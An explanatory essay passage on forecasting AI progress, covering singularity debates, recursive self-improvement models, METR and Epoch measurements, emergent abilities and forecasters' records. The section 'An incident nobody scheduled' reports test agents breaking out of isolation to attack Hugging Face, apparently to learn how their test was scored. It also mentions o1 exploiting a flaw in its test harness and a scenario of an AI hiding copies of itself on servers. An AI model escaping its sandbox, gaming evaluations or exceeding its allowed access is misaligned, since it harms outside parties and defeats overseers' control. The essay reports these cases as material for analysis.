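Critics also object that Hanson's chains of reasoning are too long. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Drexler's designs had the same problem, but he could leave wide safety margins at each step, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a claim about ems' marriages.

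In his defence, Hanson says he set out to find the most likely answer to each of many questions and did not expect all the answers to be right. He wrote that if his main assumptions held, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations, a figure close to the critics' own. He also argued that a scenario with even a small chance of happening deserves careful study, since people have written far more about the past than about the future.

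Many of Hanson's conclusions don't depend on one another, so a single mistake wouldn't necessarily ruin the book. A conclusion that needs only three independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, has a 73 per cent chance of being right. But some mistakes would undermine many of his conclusions. If ems were unwilling to work for low pay, he would be wrong about wages, the number of ems and who owned the cities, even if the rest of his reasoning about each was correct.

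## Whether AI breaks with past technological change

AI companies release new systems every few months, so people can check forecasts about AI far sooner than forecasts about Hanson's copied minds or a world without ageing. Researchers disagree mainly about how fast AI will change the world. Some expect roughly the pace of electricity or computers, in which case models of earlier technologies should still be useful. Others expect much faster change, because AI can help to improve itself.

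### A surge, not a singularity

Max More, the advocate of life extension, took the first view in the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that they would then quickly go far beyond it. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to make themselves much cleverer. A machine that thought very fast would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before becoming noticeably more productive.

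Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of changing how people and organisations work. Their main historical example is electric power. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit the work.

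Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker reported good results, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or pictures. It helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures suggest that many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. They are weaker evidence of how much people use it now, because AI has improved enormously since the survey.

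In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" does not mean predictable. Someone in 1900 with an accurate forecast of how quickly cars would spread could have planned petrol stations and still not foreseen the suburbs.

Their claim is also conditional. In November 2025 they wrote a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI, if built soon, would not be a normal technology. So they disagree largely about how soon it will be built.

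### Curves that bend

Critics of the singularity have long complained that its supporters simply extend a curve. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered much less. The comparison depends on which inventions one counts, and several readers replied with long lists of their own.

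Nordmann's argument against extending curves is better, partly because we can now check one of his examples. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters, and enthusiasts expected the method to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that overcoming this would require a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The forecast failed. In 2021 a paralysed man managed about 18 words a minute by imagining handwriting, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation. But two years later, teams in California reached 62 and 78 words a minute by decoding attempts to speak. Nordmann was right to distrust the curve, although the enthusiasts may prove wrong by only a decade or so.

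In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so many advocates assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, much like von Foerster's failed population curve.

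Thorstad thinks such growth would soon become hard to sustain because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. Bottlenecks are another problem. If a machine does nine-tenths of a job instantly but can't speed up the rest, the whole job gets only ten times faster.

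He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Under the chess rating formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

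His other arguments make it very likely that growth will slow eventually, as he says it does in nearly every field. They don't show whether it will slow before or after machines have far surpassed us.

### Two ways of reading history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) say they think the dispute is only superficially about technology. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In their view, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence is possible outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology tends to accelerate, advance steadily or stagnate. They think scientific proof can't settle these questions.

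The transformationalist way of reading history is more than a century old. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics favour S-shaped curves, in which growth eventually levels off. Theodore Modis, who has fitted such curves to a great many trends, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Kurzweil told Modis that they differed only about how long the curves would take to flatten, which can't be determined from the early part of an S-curve.

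Fisher and Severini are right that neither man derived his curve from a tested theory of invention. But they go too far in treating the third question as a matter of outlook. In their own terms, technology accelerates when innovations outpace bottlenecks and stagnates when innovations fall behind. The relative pace of the two can be partly measured, and economists have begun to do this for AI research.

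### Good's loop, with numbers

The argument for a break goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Hanson objected in 1998 that better tools had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had also become harder.

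*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), turns this disagreement into a testable condition about the efficiency of AI algorithms. Efficiency doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing. If doubling efficiency makes further gains arrive exactly twice as fast, the percentage growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If it makes them arrive more than twice as fast, the growth rate itself rises, even without additional researchers or computers.

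Better algorithms affect the pace of further gains in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make AI more capable, which makes it more useful in research. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

where each letter is the percentage effect of a 1 per cent increase. Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of improvement, b is the effect of more capable AI on that pace, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capability. If a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually fizzles out. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

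Good could therefore be right that machines will take over AI research but wrong about the explosion, if new ideas get harder to find at a fast enough rate. The values can also change as research runs short of data or computers, so an acceleration might soon stop.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain per point since companies released coding agents has been about 9 per cent, though the researchers think it is rising. Because these gains compound, a 15-point rise in the index over a year would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 at 9 per cent a point, and by about 8 at 15 per cent.

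The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people can misjudge this badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools are much better now. In a later note for METR (2026), two of the economists list several reasons why an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

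Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even this loop can't make capability infinite by any finite date unless the time per cycle quickly shrinks towards zero. If each generation of AI took a month to build, and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 3, 4 and so on, capability would be about six billion times higher after a year, but it would still be finite on every date.

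### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark argued that governments should prepare for AI that speeds up its own development. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The group thinks this might compress years of progress into months, even if ideas become harder to find. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the group also accepts that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could prevent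 it.

Companies report that AI's share of their work is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it accepted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. GovAI cites Anthropic's later figure that AI did 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The 26 and 1 per cent figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. These shares also don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work and people spent the time saved on the rest, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

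In one contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR asked six AI models to continue from a version that people had already tuned carefully, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they added little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples. A robot that clears the low branches saves a lot of time once, but progress keeps accelerating only if each new robot reaches high enough to help build a better one.

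More, like Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses how slowly the physical world and institutions change. That applies less to AI research than to medicine or manufacturing, because much AI research happens on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes how better software alone could make AI much more capable on existing chips. Researchers would still need those chips for experiments, though, and would have to share them among far more projects.

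Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that AI research needs from the broad ones that other businesses need, which could partly reconcile the two views. AI might improve very fast at the narrow skills and much more slowly at the broad ones. Progress could then be explosive in a few laboratories while hospitals kept adopting AI at their usual pace. If the narrow skills turned out to produce general ones, hospitals would be under much more pressure to adopt AI faster.

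The word "explosion" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which hardly anyone literally expects. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought an explosion at least as likely as not, but there the term meant only that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading AI developers say the singularity has arrived, meaning that machines have begun to speed up their own development. That would fall within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, but he meant minds greater than human, which is a much stronger condition.

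### Two measures of progress

The most regular record of AI progress is probably the index that Cunningham and colleagues used. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 for March 2023, GPT-5 150 for August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 for September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch puts the rise since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, or 14 in a September 2026 update. Extending that line from GPT-5 would have predicted Astra's score to within a point or two.

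But Epoch estimates that progress was about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The earlier trend implied a score of about 150 in September 2026, and GPT-5 reached that score a year earlier.

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time. This horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It grows exponentially, which is the kind of evidence Thorstad said nobody had produced, although completing long computer tasks is only part of intelligence.

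In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. A two-year forecast would show the horizon growing elevenfold with a doubling time of seven months, 64-fold with four months, and nearly 300-fold with 89 days.

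METR's tasks then became too short to settle the matter. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the trend is of little help to forecasters beyond that point.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Progress on a single test can be far more abrupt than either measure suggests. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5 per cent. In July Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with additional software designed partly by OpenAI, but the lower figure is the fair comparison with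 the others. At its usual pace, Epoch's index would have risen by only about seven points in those months.

Researchers had argued about such jumps a few years earlier. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train the model. Over a very wide range, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced loss by about 11 per cent. But in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks, including simple arithmetic, at which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They thought nobody could have predicted these abilities by studying the small models.

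Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each of the ten symbols in an answer right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
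| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The model improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then jumps. This explanation was a good answer to anyone who thought something mysterious happened inside the larger models. The abilities remained hard to forecast, because a user who needs correct sums cares about the right-hand column, and a forecaster still has to know how p will change.

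Loss alone can't settle that, because it is a coarse-grained measure, an average over all kinds of text. Arithmetic is such a small part of that text that a model could learn to add with almost no effect on its loss. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss, and its success on a set of programming problems, from smaller models. For the loss prediction, those models used no more than a ten-thousandth as much computing. But on another task, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

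Later work has made new abilities slightly easier to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving smaller models extra training on a task could reveal that an ability was about to appear, in some cases in models trained with up to four times as much computing. This helps only a short way ahead, and only with abilities someone has already thought to test. Nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict that companies would soon train models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. That training improved results in mathematics and programming in a way the old loss curves didn't cover.

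### An incident nobody scheduled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

People had foreseen the general kind of event. OpenAI itself reported in 2024 that when the target of a hacking test failed to start, o1 exploited a flaw in the surrounding test system to get the answer. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a scenario in which a company would have, by January 2027, a system able to hack into servers and hide copies of itself there. But neither gave a probability that hundreds of agents would cooperate against an outside company in the summer of 2026, and no well-known forecast did. Insurers can't predict which houses will burn down either, but they can estimate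 how many will from long records of fires. Nobody had such records for agents like these.

### Forecasters on the record

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

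This counts against people who expected AI to stall, but less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had agreed that most benchmarks would soon be too easy. Other forecasts have overestimated AI's effects. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton had extended a trend in image recognition to the whole job, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility.

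Forecasts of when AI will reach the most important milestones still differ by more than twenty years. In May 2026 Clark gave about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and its superforecasters gave 2047.

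Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between these people's predictions. The institute's definition requires a machine to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which could take years longer than automating AI research. The predictions also depend on whether someone expects the loop to sustain itself, with later milestones following quickly, or expects bottlenecks that put decades between them.

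### What keeps the line straight

People have modelled AI's overall progress quite well for a year or so ahead, but they have been bad at predicting when milestones will arrive, which ability will come next and what particular incidents will occur. The overall trend is easier to model because it averages over many tests, companies and methods, so a disappointment in one place often offsets a surprise in another. But the trend only summarises what people have done so far. Unlike conservation of energy, which holds whatever engineers decide, Epoch's index keeps rising only as long as companies pay for more computers and researchers find better methods.

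The cost of training gives a rough idea of how long that could last. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price of the most expensive training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, by about 2040 a single run would cost more than the world now produces in a year. Growth in spending must therefore slow before then, just as the nine months of pregnancy set a last possible date for von Foerster's curve to break down. The estimate can't be used to predict whether growth will slow as early as next year, or whether cheaper methods will keep the index rising after it does.

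The trend could also end because people decide to end it. GovAI's summary lists a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities among the measures for governments to consider. A few governments acting together could probably change this trend, though they could not change a physical constant such as the speed of light.
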